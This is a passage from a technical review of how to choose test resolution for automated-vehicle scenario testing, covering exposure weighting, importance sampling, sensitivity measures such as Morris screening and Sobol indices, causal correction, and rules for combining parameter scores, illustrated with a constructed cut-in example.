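| Scenario 1 | 6 speeds × 3 times × 6 position–heading pairs = 108 | 7 × 4 × 23 = 644 | 83% |
| Scenario 2 | 6 speeds × 6 headings × 3 times × 6 positions = 648 | 8 × 8 × 6 × 7 = 2,688 | 76% |

Both columns have the same probability-weighted variance. This measure favors the method because it gives little weight to coarse groups of rare values. Weissensteiner and Stettinger did not compare how many failures the smaller and larger test sets would find.

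Stefani and colleagues object that an earlier version of the method does not account for complex interactions between parameters and still suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Clustering heading and position together partly addresses the first objection. The second still applies, because ten parameters with six values each would produce about 60 million tests.

### Multiplying danger by exposure

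Exposure does not measure danger. In the illustration, the most common cut-ins are slow ones at medium gaps, which are easy to handle. Several researchers therefore multiply exposure by a measure of danger.

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, took the idea from the ratings in ISO 26262 but replaced the classes with probabilities, which can meaningfully be multiplied. They define the criticality *V* of a concrete scenario *x* as

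*V*(*x*) = *P*(*S* | *x*) × *P*(*x*)

*P*(*x*) is the exposure to scenario *x*. *P*(*S* | *x*) is the probability that a surrogate has an accident in that scenario. The surrogate is a simple driver model that stands in for the automated vehicle. It is calibrated with data from human drivers because little data from automated vehicles is public.

In the constructed illustration, the formula for the remaining gap *M* can serve as the surrogate, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². Only three of the 18 bin combinations then contain collisions:

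| Gap | Closing speed | Share of cut-ins that crash | Exposure | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 10–15 m/s | 81% | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| 20–30 m | 10–15 m/s | 14% | 0.45% | 0.06% |
| 10–20 m | 5–10 m/s | 5% | 0.85% | 0.05% |
| 30–40 m | 0–5 m/s | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Feng and colleagues put all scenarios above a criticality threshold into a library. They draw most tests from the library, in proportion to criticality, and a small share from everything else. Dangerous scenarios are then far more common in the tests than on the road, so they correct for this when estimating the accident rate:

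estimated accident rate = (1/*n*) × Σ [*P*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *A*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of tests, *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of choosing scenario *x*ᵢ for a test, and *A*ᵢ is 1 if the test ends in an accident and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in the illustration 95% of tests come from the three combinations with collisions. The most dangerous combination then makes up about 51% of tests but only 0.15% of real cut-ins, so each crash in it counts as 0.003 of a crash.

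Feng and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as every scenario has some chance of selection. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) divides cut-ins into 3,420 scenarios, with steps of 2 m and 0.4 m/s, and keeps 184 in the library. Estimating a simulated vehicle's accident rate took 51 tests, compared with about 96,300 for the same precision when scenarios were chosen as often as they occur in traffic. Criticality in this study determined how often each scenario was tested, while the steps stayed uniform.

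The savings depend on how closely the surrogate resembles the vehicle, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the vehicle in the illustration has a software fault that makes it crash at gaps of 30 to 40 m and closing speeds below 5 m/s. This combination makes up 20% of cut-ins, but the surrogate never crashes there. If the 15 combinations outside the library share 5% of the tests equally, a series of 51 tests has a 16% chance of including the faulty combination. The estimate is still correct on average, because a crash there would count 60 times, but most short test series would miss the fault.

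The Dutch research organization TNO also multiplies danger by exposure, but for whole types of scenario. In *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2021), de Gelder and colleagues divide risk into exposure, severity and controllability, as ISO 26262 does. They apply the method in three types of scenario to a system that controls a car's speed. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), they multiply the expected values of the three aspects. They estimate exposure from recordings of experienced drivers on a set route, and severity and controllability from simulations.

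The 2023 paper objects that exposure depends on the automated vehicle itself. For example, a cautious vehicle that leaves a long gap ahead may face more cut-ins than a human driver would. This objection also applies to the other methods that estimate exposure from human driving. Weissensteiner and Stettinger expect the distributions to change as automated vehicles become more common.

### Should rare conditions count for less?

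Researchers disagree about whether testers may neglect a condition because it is rare. Feng and colleagues argue that most other work overvalues worst cases. They point out that a meteor hitting a car is extremely dangerous, but testing it would reveal nothing useful about how well the car drives. To avoid the curse of dimensionality, they give every scenario a chance of being selected instead of testing every combination.

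Stefani and colleagues require at least one test in every relevant combination, however unlikely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that the ODD has no safety gaps, and a gap can be improbable and still unsafe. Stefani and colleagues concede that treating all bins equally can direct effort toward improbable conditions, and they provide an optional probability filter for such cases.

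In the illustration, the most dangerous combination is also the rarest, at 0.15% of cut-ins. Engineers could leave it out and still reach 99.85% coverage by probability, above the suggested threshold of 99.73%. Yet it accounts for 53% of the crashes that the surrogate predicts. At the 4.71 cut-ins per hour that de Gelder and Op den Camp counted, a car would meet it about once every 142 hours. Multiplying probability by danger would keep this combination in the tests, but only because the surrogate predicts the danger.

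Exposure estimates are also least reliable for rare conditions, and Weissensteiner and Stettinger warn that poor prior information could misdirect testing.

The two approaches support different claims. With exposure data and the correction for selection, testers can estimate how often the vehicle will crash. They can then compare the estimate with a tolerable rate for each level of severity, as *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes, but they cannot claim to have searched the whole parameter space. Weissensteiner and Stettinger's criteria support a more modest claim about how thoroughly the tests represent expected traffic, and they state that the criteria do not give an accident probability.

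Testers who cover every combination can say they have tested every relevant region at the chosen resolution, but they cannot derive an accident rate without exposure data. Stefani and colleagues call such coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, because one test in a bin does not prove that the system behaves correctly throughout the bin.

EASA in fact asks for both completeness and representativeness, meaning that the data should also follow the distribution expected in operation. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose checking representativeness first, one parameter at a time, and then completeness. They measure the mismatch between the expected shares *P* and the shares in the data *Q* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

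*D* = Σ *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*)

*D* is zero when the shares match, and they suggest treating a value of 0.5 or more as a failure. This is their own guideline, not a regulatory limit.

One test in each of the illustration's 18 combinations would be complete but not representative. Each closing-speed bin would contain a third of the tests, whereas the expected shares are 80%, 17% and 3%, so *D* ≈ 0.51. To match these shares exactly and still test all six combinations with the highest closing speeds, the engineers would need 200 tests, because six is 3% of 200.

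## Measuring how strongly each parameter changes the outcome

Sensitivity analysis measures how the outcome changes when a parameter changes, which exposure data and expert ratings do not show. It compares the safety measure *M* across many runs with different parameter values. *Taming Uncertainty in Critical Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* proposes this kind of analysis to help testers choose scenario parameters. Four measures of sensitivity are useful for setting test resolution, and they can rank the same parameters in very different orders.

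### Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest measure starts from a baseline, changes one parameter by an amount Δ and leaves the others alone:

change in *M* = *M*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ + Δ, …, *x*ₖ) − *M*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ, …, *x*ₖ)

For *k* parameters, this takes *k* + 1 runs, one for the baseline and one for each parameter. Dividing the change in the outcome by Δ gives an approximate slope. If engineers have the model's equations, they can calculate exact slopes alongside the simulation. *Sensitivity Analysis for Vehicle Dynamics Models* (Nolte, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) does this for a car model with 39 parameters.

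Slopes for parameters in different units can't be compared directly. To compare them, engineers can multiply each slope by the parameter's range, or calculate an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the outcome for a 1% change in the parameter.

The result depends on the baseline. In the constructed cut-in illustration, suppose the baseline is the middle of every range: a gap of 40 m, a closing speed of 7.5 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². Changing the braking from 3 to 9 m/s² then changes the remaining gap by 6.3 m. If the baseline closing speed is 15 m/s instead, the same change in braking changes the remaining gap by 25 m.

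A change of baseline can even reverse the ranking of two parameters. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (Bozkurt, 2026) models cars that exchange data with a roadside radio station. The number of cars competing for the radio channel is proportional to *J*(1 − *v*/*V*), where *J* is the density of cars in a complete jam, *v* is their speed and *V* is their speed on an empty road. A 1% rise in *J* always increases this number by 1%, but a 1% rise in *v* reduces it by *v*/(*V* − *v*) percent. If *V* is 160 km/h, that reduction is 0.14% at 20 km/h, about a seventh of the effect of jam density, and 7% at 140 km/h, seven times the effect of jam density.

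One-at-a-time changes can also miss a parameter completely if its effect depends on another parameter. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams. They demonstrate the problem with artificial data on how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The data follow this formula, where each factor is −1 at its low value and +1 at its high value:

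*y* = 3 + *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − 2*x*₂*x*₃ + noise

Here *x*₁ is the other vehicle's sideways offset, *x*₂ its orientation and *x*₃ the automated vehicle's speed. A fourth factor, rain, has no effect. Varying one factor at a time over 100 experiments revealed the effects of offset and speed but not of orientation, because the baseline speed was low (*x*₃ = −1) and the two terms containing *x*₂ canceled out. At high speed, changing the orientation would have changed *y* by 8.

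A factorial plan, which tests every combination of low and high values, detected the effect of orientation with only 96 experiments. Its confidence intervals were also about a third narrower. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added parameter and reaches 1,024 for ten.

Engineers can test a balanced selection of the combinations instead. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) used such a plan and found that takeover style and the proportion of large vehicles significantly affected traffic conflicts. A statistically significant effect probably exists, but it may be small.

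### Morris screening

Morris screening repeats the one-at-a-time procedure from *r* random starting points. Each repetition gives one "elementary effect" per parameter:

*E*ᵢ = [*M*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ + Δ, …, *x*ₖ) − *M*(*x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ, …, *x*ₖ)] / Δ

Engineers then calculate the mean of the absolute values |*E*ᵢ| and the standard deviation of *E*ᵢ. The mean estimates the parameter's overall influence. As *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) explains, absolute values prevent positive and negative effects from canceling out. A large standard deviation means the effect varies across the parameter space, either because the parameter's effect is nonlinear or because it depends on other parameters. Engineers cannot tell from this method which of the two is the cause.

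The method takes *r*(*k* + 1) runs for *k* parameters. According to *The Uranie platform* (2018), *r* is usually between 5 and 10, so ten parameters need at most about 110 runs.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026), a review with co-authors from Renault and Stellantis, describes Morris screening as a first step before a more computationally intensive analysis. The worst mistake at this stage is to drop an influential parameter, because no later analysis will include it. The review points to an adaptive version of Morris screening that takes more samples for parameters that seem unimportant.

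### The slope bound

The slope bound of a parameter is the steepest slope anywhere in a region:

*L*ᵢ = max |∂*M*/∂*x*ᵢ|

It limits how much the outcome can differ between a tested point *x* and an untested point *y* in the same region:

|*M*(*x*) − *M*(*y*)| ≤ *L*₁|*x*₁ − *y*₁| + … + *L*ₖ|*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ|

Engineers can convert slope bounds into bin widths because of this guarantee, which none of the other three measures provides. They can rank parameters by multiplying each slope bound by the parameter's range.

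Engineers can calculate the steepest slope from a formula for *M*, but finding it with a simulator is harder because they can only sample slopes. The steepest one they find may be well below the true maximum, and no fixed number of runs is enough for every system. In the cut-in illustration, the slope for braking exceeds half its maximum in only about 3% of the parameter space, so ten random starting points would have about a 27% chance of including at least one point in that region.

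If the outcome jumps, for example because the vehicle's software suddenly fails to recognize the other car, its slope has no finite bound. Samples on either side of the jump may not reveal it.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the outcome among the parameters. The first-order index measures a parameter's effect on its own:

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*M* | *x*ᵢ]) / Var(*M*)

E[*M* | *x*ᵢ] is the average outcome when *x*ᵢ has a certain value and all other parameters vary. If this average hardly changes with *x*ᵢ, the index is close to zero. The total-effect index also includes every interaction that involves the parameter:

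*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*M* | all parameters except *x*ᵢ)] / Var(*M*)

The total-effect index *T*ᵢ is the share of the outcome's variance that remains, on average, when every other parameter is fixed. The difference between *T*ᵢ and the first-order index *S*ᵢ measures how much of the parameter's influence comes from interactions. A parameter can have a first-order index of zero and still matter, so engineers should check the total-effect index before dropping a parameter.

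To estimate the indices, engineers fill two tables, *A* and *B*, each with *N* random combinations of parameter values. For each parameter, they copy *A* and replace that parameter's column with the one from *B*. The resulting *k* + 2 tables of *N* rows require *N*(*k* + 2) runs, the same total that *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives. A parameter's total-effect index is half the average squared difference in *M* between matching rows of *A* and that parameter's copy, divided by the variance of *M*.

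| Measure | Runs | 4 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time change | *k* + 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Morris screening, *r* = 10 | *r*(*k* + 1) | 50 | 110 |
| Slope bound | No fixed number | – | – |
| Sobol indices, *N* = 1,000 | *N*(*k* + 2) | 6,000 | 12,000 |

The required *N* depends on the system and the desired precision. Bozkurt used 8,192, which comes to 98,304 evaluations for ten parameters. This was practical because the radio model consists of formulas. A simulator that takes one second per run would need 27 hours.

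The standard indices also require the outcome to be a single number and, as Barbedienne and colleagues note, the parameters to be independent. If short gaps and low closing speeds tend to occur together, for example, the variance in the outcome cannot be divided cleanly between gap and closing speed.

The extra effort can prevent false conclusions. In *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic*, Le Maitre and Prorok (2020) simulated automated vehicles on a motorway interchange. They varied how much the vehicles differed from each other in 11 control parameters, such as target speed and maximum acceleration. They measured traffic throughput, the rate of lane changes as a proxy for safety, and average acceleration as a proxy for comfort.

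A one-at-a-time analysis with 550 simulations found that target speed had by far the strongest effect and that three other parameters had weaker effects. Le Maitre and Prorok then calculated Sobol indices from 36,000 points. The index for target speed was about 0.95 for all three outcomes. The other indices were indistinguishable from zero, even when the analysis left out variation in target speed, which might have hidden weaker effects.

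Chance could explain at least some of the weaker effects in the first analysis. With 11 parameters and three outcomes, there were 33 significance tests at the 5% level, so one or two would be positive on average even if no parameter had any effect.

### Using fast surrogate models

If a simulation takes a minute, the 6,000 runs for four parameters take about four days. Engineers can reduce the time by fitting a surrogate, a fast mathematical approximation of the simulator, to fewer runs. They then calculate the indices from the surrogate.

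*Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) trained a surrogate on 2,000 simulated wheel designs and then drew 40,000 samples from it. In a test of pulling performance, the wheel's outer radius had a first-order index of 0.77 and a total-effect index of 0.87.

A Gaussian process is a common surrogate that gives both a prediction and an estimate of its uncertainty. For some versions, engineers can calculate Sobol indices from a formula, as *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008) shows. *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes* applied a Gaussian process to the parameters of a logical scenario.

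Surrogates are harder to build for vehicles that use neural networks to interpret camera images. *GAS* (Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) first replaces the perception system with a statistical model of its errors, then fits a polynomial to the whole vehicle. Its five test scenarios covered crop-monitoring vehicles, self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft. The Sobol indices had an average error of 0.0004 and a maximum error of 0.06.

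The calculation was only 1.4 times faster on average than with the original models. Part of the time goes to collecting data for the error model, which took 8.5 hours for one crop-monitoring vehicle. Engineers can reuse that model when they change the vehicle's control software, so the time saved grows over several rounds of development.

An error of 0.06 hardly matters for a parameter with a sensitivity index of 0.8, but it could hide the effect of a weak parameter. A smooth surrogate can also flatten a sudden failure, so it is a poor basis for slope bounds unless engineers check it against the simulator where the slope is steepest.

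### Causal effects in recorded traffic

In recorded traffic, unlike in simulation, a third factor may influence both a parameter and the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers record 2,000 cut-ins and count the near misses:

| | Low closing speed | High closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 32 of 800 (4%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Light traffic | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
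| All cut-ins | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

Within each type of traffic, cut-ins at a high closing speed are twice as dangerous as those at a low closing speed. They seem safer overall because dense traffic leads to both lower closing speeds and shorter gaps, and the shorter gaps cause more near misses.

Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, correct for this with the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Experts draw a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The notation do(*X* = *x*) means that someone sets *X* to *x* from outside, regardless of what normally determines it. If a set of factors *S* accounts for all the misleading associations between *X* and the outcome *Y*, engineers can calculate the effect of this intervention from ordinary recordings:

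P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σₛ P(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *S* = *s*) × P(*S* = *s*)

In the illustration, *S* is traffic density, and cut-ins are split equally between the two types of traffic. The corrected rate of near misses is 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 1% = 4.5% for high closing speeds and 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 2.25% for low ones.

Koopmann and colleagues define two measures of a condition's effect on a safety measure φ, where higher values mean more danger:

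average causal effect = E[φ | do(condition present)] − E[φ | do(condition absent)]

relative causal effect = E[φ | do(condition present)] / E[φ | do(condition absent)]

In the illustration, high closing speed has an average effect of 2.25 percentage points and a relative effect of 2. In the paper's own small example, heavy rain has an average effect of 20 percentage points on the probability of a long braking distance and a relative effect of 1.5, so the probability is 60% with heavy rain and 40% without it.

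The correction is reliable only if the diagram is correct. In the same example, Koopmann and colleagues compare two diagrams that predict the same frequency of heavy rain but give it different causes, so matching that frequency does not prove that a diagram is correct. Realistic diagrams also require a lot of data. For reduced road friction, one sufficient set contains nine factors, including tire temperature, tire pressure and speed.

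The causal measures compare a condition's presence with its absence, so they do not show where within a range the outcome changes fastest. Their result also depends on the threshold engineers choose for the condition. Heavy rain, for example, starts at 7.6 mm per hour in the American definition and at 10 mm in the German one. Koopmann and colleagues warn that an extremely low threshold could make the effect disappear. These measures are therefore most useful for deciding which parameters to include and for checking conclusions from recordings. Simulation avoids the problem of hidden third factors, but its results apply to real traffic only if the simulated causes work as the real ones do.

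### The four measures in the cut-in example

The constructed cut-in illustration is simple enough to calculate all four measures exactly. The remaining gap is *M* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*), and every value within a parameter's range is equally likely. The slope bounds are:

- **Gap:** the slope is always 1, and 1 × 60 m = 60 m.
- **Closing speed:** the slope is *t* + *v*/*a* in size, which is at most 0.7 + 15/3 = 5.7 s, and 5.7 × 15 = 85.5 m.
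- **Braking:** the slope is *v*²/(2*a*²), which is at most 225/18 = 12.5 m per m/s², and 12.5 × 6 = 75 m.
- **Reaction time:** the slope is *v* in size, which is at most 15 m/s, and 15 × 0.4 = 6 m.

In the one-at-a-time column below, each parameter varies over its full range while the others stay at the middle of theirs. The Morris figures come from changing each parameter by very small steps from many starting points, and are multiplied by that parameter's range.

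| Parameter | One at a time | Morris mean | Morris standard deviation | Slope bound × range | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 60 m | 60 m | 0 m | 60 m | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Closing speed | 26 m | 28 m | 14 m | 85.5 m | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Braking | 6.3 m | 8.3 m | 10.5 m | 75 m | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Reaction time | 3 m | 3 m | 1.7 m | 6 m | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Braking is almost negligible by the total-effect index but ranks second by slope bound, because variance averages over the whole parameter space, while the slope bound depends only on where the outcome changes fastest. In half of the space, the closing speed is below 7.5 m/s, and braking can change the remaining gap by at most 6.3 m. Including these harmless cases in the average masks how much braking matters in the dangerous ones. The wide range of gaps also accounts for 300 m² of the total variance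 of 378 m², which makes every other parameter's share small.

The average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the engineers treat braking as unimportant and test it only at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 15 m/s and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the vehicle needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m to stop, so every test with a longer gap passes. If the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m, and every gap below that ends in a collision. The tests would miss all the collisions at gaps between 26.25 and 45 m, almost a third of the gap's range.

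The slope bound, in contrast, overstates a parameter's effect. The 75 m for braking comes from applying the steepest slope across the whole range, but the slope falls quickly as braking improves. Braking can change the outcome by at most 25 m, compared with 48 m for closing speed and 60 m for the gap. It would rank third by this measure, though 25 m is still far from negligible. Calculating slope bounds separately for smaller regions reduces the overstatement.

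In the Morris results, the standard deviation for braking is larger than the mean, which shows that the effect of braking is concentrated in part of the parameter space. An engineer who looked only at the mean would miss this.

### Choosing a measure

Changing one parameter at a time is suitable for understanding a system near a known operating point. Werling and colleagues recommend local slopes for adjusting settings that have no uncertainty, such as the threshold that triggers a safety function. Morris screening is better for shortening a long list of parameters, provided that engineers keep those whose effects have a low mean but a high standard deviation.

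Total-effect indices show which parameters account for most of the variation in the outcome. They help engineers decide where better data would make predictions more precise, but a low index does not make it safe to test a parameter coarsely. Deciding how coarsely to test requires slope bounds, because a failure can lie between two tests if the outcome changes steeply in even one region. If engineers cannot establish reliable bounds, they can at least repeat the variance analysis in the dangerous part of the parameter space. In the cut-in example, limiting the gap to 10–30 m and the closing speed to 10–15 m/s raises the total-effect index of braking from 0.02 to 0.31, higher than the index of closing speed (0.23).

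Werling and colleagues advise keeping even a weak parameter if it affects several redundant components. For instance, a condition that slightly impairs both the camera and the radar could make them fail together.

All these scores depend on the parameter ranges, and some also depend on how likely each value is. With the invented traffic shares from the exposure example, in which 80% of cut-ins have a closing speed below 5 m/s, the total-effect index of braking would fall from 0.02 to 0.006. The slope bound would stay the same because it doesn't depend on how often values occur, but it would change if the engineers extended the range of closing speeds.

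The scores also apply to only one system. Suppose a different vehicle in the illustration sometimes recognizes the other car late, so that its reaction time ranges from 0.3 to 2 seconds. The total-effect index of reaction time would rise from 0.003 to 0.04, twice that of braking, and the product of its slope bound and range would rise from 6 to 25.5 m. A software update could have the same effect, so engineers would need to recalculate the scores after any change that might affect how the vehicle responds.

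## Combining several scores into one

In the constructed cut-in example, braking ranks second of the four parameters by slope bound but accounts for only about 2% of the variance. Engineers have to resolve this difference to choose a bin width for braking, and they can do so by merging the two scores into one number or setting a separate threshold for each.

Slope scores are in meters and variance scores are shares, so combining them requires a common scale. In the table below, each score is divided by the highest score of its kind. The last three columns combine the scaled scores in different ways.

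| Parameter | Slope score | Variance score | Maximum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Closing speed | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Braking | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Reaction time | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.0002 |

### What each rule assumes

The **maximum** keeps only a parameter's highest score, so braking stays at 0.88. Taking the maximum assumes that a given number means the same on both scales, which depends on how engineers scale the scores. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) scales each kind of score so that it adds up to 1 across all parameters. In the illustration, that scaling would reduce braking from 88% of the top combined score to 42%.

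The **weighted mean** lets a low score offset a high one. According to *Ratings and rankings* (2011), the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one score can replace the other. With equal weights, 0.1 more on variance makes up for 0.1 less on slope. The mean also counts overlapping scores twice. Suppose engineers add the one-at-a-time results, which are similar to the variance scores and give braking 0.11. The mean for braking then falls from 0.45 to 0.34 while the maximum stays at 0.88, although the added results contain almost no new information.

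The **product** needs no common scale, because multiplying all the slope scores by a constant changes every product by the same factor. It does need a true zero, and one low score can pull the result down. Braking scores 0.03, about the same as its variance score. Taking the square root gives the geometric mean, which is 0.16 for braking, and leaves the ranking unchanged. A score of exactly zero makes the whole product zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organizations use AI, replaces zeros with 10⁻⁹ to keep the geometric mean defined. The result is still close to zero, since the geometric mean of 1 and 10⁻⁹ is 0.00003.

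**Separate thresholds** avoid the need to scale the scores. For example, engineers could divide a parameter finely if its slope bound times its range is at least 20 m or its total-effect index is at least 0.05. Braking qualifies through its slope alone, and the record shows which threshold it met. It would fail if the rule required both. The drawback is that treatment changes abruptly at each threshold, so values of 19 m and 21 m can lead to different resolutions.

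### Which rule leads to more testing

For scores between 0 and 1, the maximum is never lower than the mean, and the mean is never lower than the product. Using the maximum therefore errs towards more testing, which is usually better than too little because wasted simulation time does less harm than a missed failure.

Advice from other fields can point the wrong way here. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, compare rules that belong to one family:

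*M*ₚ = (Σ *w*ⱼ *s*ⱼᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*ⱼ are the scores and *w*ⱼ their weights, which add up to 1. Setting *p* = 1 gives the arithmetic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* falls to 0, and the minimum as *p* decreases without bound. Values below 1 are favored for wellbeing indices, where a low score is the warning sign, because good incomes should not hide bad health. A criticality index has to flag high scores instead, so engineers need *p* above 1, and the result approaches the maximum as *p* grows.

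There is also a mathematical reason not to treat slope and variance as equals. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, prove that the total-effect index *T* of a parameter has an upper limit:

*T* ≤ *C*² / (12*V*)

*C* is the slope bound times the parameter's range, and *V* is the variance of the outcome. For reaction time in the illustration, the limit is 6² / (12 × 378) ≈ 0.008, so its low slope bound guarantees a low variance share. A low variance share does not guarantee a low slope bound, as braking shows, so only a low slope bound can justify coarse testing by itself.

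Using the maximum also has drawbacks. It gives the gap, closing speed and braking nearly equal scores, which makes it hard to decide how to divide a fixed number of tests among them. It also keeps any exaggeration in the individual scores, including the one in the slope bound for braking. Replacing the slope scores with scores based on the largest change each parameter can actually cause, 25 m for braking and 60 m for the gap, would lower the maximum for braking to 0.42. Correcting an exaggerated score this way is better than averaging it with a score that does not reflect the danger.

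### When a product is justified

Multiplication makes sense when the factors are successive steps towards harm. Werling and colleagues break down the rate of injuries in a scenario this way:

injury rate = scenario rate × P(behavior) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. If any factor is zero, the injury cannot happen by that route, so a product of zero is correct. Slope and variance scores, however, both measure the same influence, and their product does not correspond to any real quantity.

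Werling and colleagues warn of errors when several of the probabilities depend on a common variable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rains during 10% of cut-ins. In rain, the automated vehicle brakes late in 10% of cut-ins, and half of those end in a collision. In dry weather, it brakes late in 1% of cut-ins, and 5% of those end in a collision. The true collision rate is 0.55% of cut-ins. An engineer who averaged each probability over all weather and then multiplied the averages would get 1.9% × 9.5% ≈ 0.18%, about a third of the true rate.

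Feng and colleagues, who multiply exposure by accident probability, also prove that choosing tests in proportion to this product would remove all random error from the estimated accident rate if the real vehicle's accident probability were the same multiple of the surrogate's in every scenario and the vehicle could never crash in a scenario outside the library. No surrogate fully meets these conditions. The proof also concerns only how often to run each scenario, so it does not imply that rare conditions can have wide bins.

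### Why one score per parameter is not enough

Each of these rules produces one number per parameter, so none of them can represent an interaction between parameters. In the cut-in illustration, going from the weakest to the strongest braking changes the remaining gap by 2.8 m at a closing speed of 5 m/s and by 25 m at 15 m/s. Any single score for braking is therefore too high for slow cut-ins or too low for fast ones.

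The aircraft study by Stefani and colleagues contains a similar case. Climbing is dangerous for an aircraft just below another but increases the separation if it is already above. The criticality of vertical rate therefore depends on the relative altitude of the two aircraft. To handle this, Stefani and colleagues excluded combinations in which the aircraft move apart and kept one score per parameter.

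The total-effect index includes interactions but does not identify the other parameters involved. For that, engineers can calculate an index for each pair:

*S*ᵢⱼ = Var(E[*M* | *x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ]) / Var(*M*) − *S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ

The pair index for closing speed and braking is only about 0.01, but that is 44% of braking's total-effect index, so the pair needs its own score.

Ignoring combinations can make coverage look much better than it is. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a coverage index with one weight per parameter:

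index = Σ *w*ⱼ × (bins tested for parameter *j*) / (all bins for parameter *j*)

They divided five parameters into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins, which gives 15,120 combinations, and ran more than 1,000 scenarios. The index reached its maximum of 1.0, but the tests included only 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical. Nine well-chosen tests would have been enough for an index of 1.0, whatever the weights.

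The same can happen in the illustration. Six tests can cover all six gap bins and all three closing-speed bins while pairing short gaps only with low closing speeds. Every test would pass, and the engineers would miss all the collisions.

One remedy is to count pairs as well. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, assess driving tests in AI-generated simulations with this formula:

coverage = α × (weighted coverage of single dimensions) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

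They include pairs because failures often arise from a combination of context and behavior. With α = 0.5, the six tests in the illustration would score 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 33% ≈ 67%. The average still doesn't show which part is weak, and Cui and colleagues report eight separate measures at the end instead of a single score.

Covering every pair of bins takes far fewer tests than covering every full combination. Ten parameters with ten bins each have 10 billion full combinations but only 4,500 pairs of bins, and each test covers 45 of those pairs. However, some failures occur only when three conditions combine. In the illustration, a cut-in at a gap of 35 m causes a collision if the closing speed is 15 m/s and the braking is 3 m/s², but not if either value is moderate. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes an algorithm that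 uses parameter weights and covers interactions among any chosen number of parameters. A second step draws specific values from the selected intervals.

When danger occupies a small or diagonal part of the parameter space, engineers need scores for regions. At one intersection in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, the dangerous runs lay along a diagonal, so whether one parameter's value was dangerous depended on the other's. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) ran 1,880 simulations of emergency maneuvers at a T-junction. An intermediate mode for limiting damage applied in only 1.9% of the feasible parameter space. Fifty random tests would have a 38% chance of missing a region of that size.

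### Region scores in DiCriTest

Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *DiCriTest*, score regions directly. They divide every parameter's range into equal intervals, so that each region is a bin combination, and calculate

*K* = *F* / *D*

*D* is the number of tests run in the region, and *F* is the number of those that were critical, meaning the system failed its task or used up its permitted attempts. Interactions between parameters need no special treatment because the score is for the combination of parameter values.

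The score is unreliable for regions with few tests, and untested regions have no score. A region with one critical run in three has *K* = 1/3, while a region with none in three has *K* = 0, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

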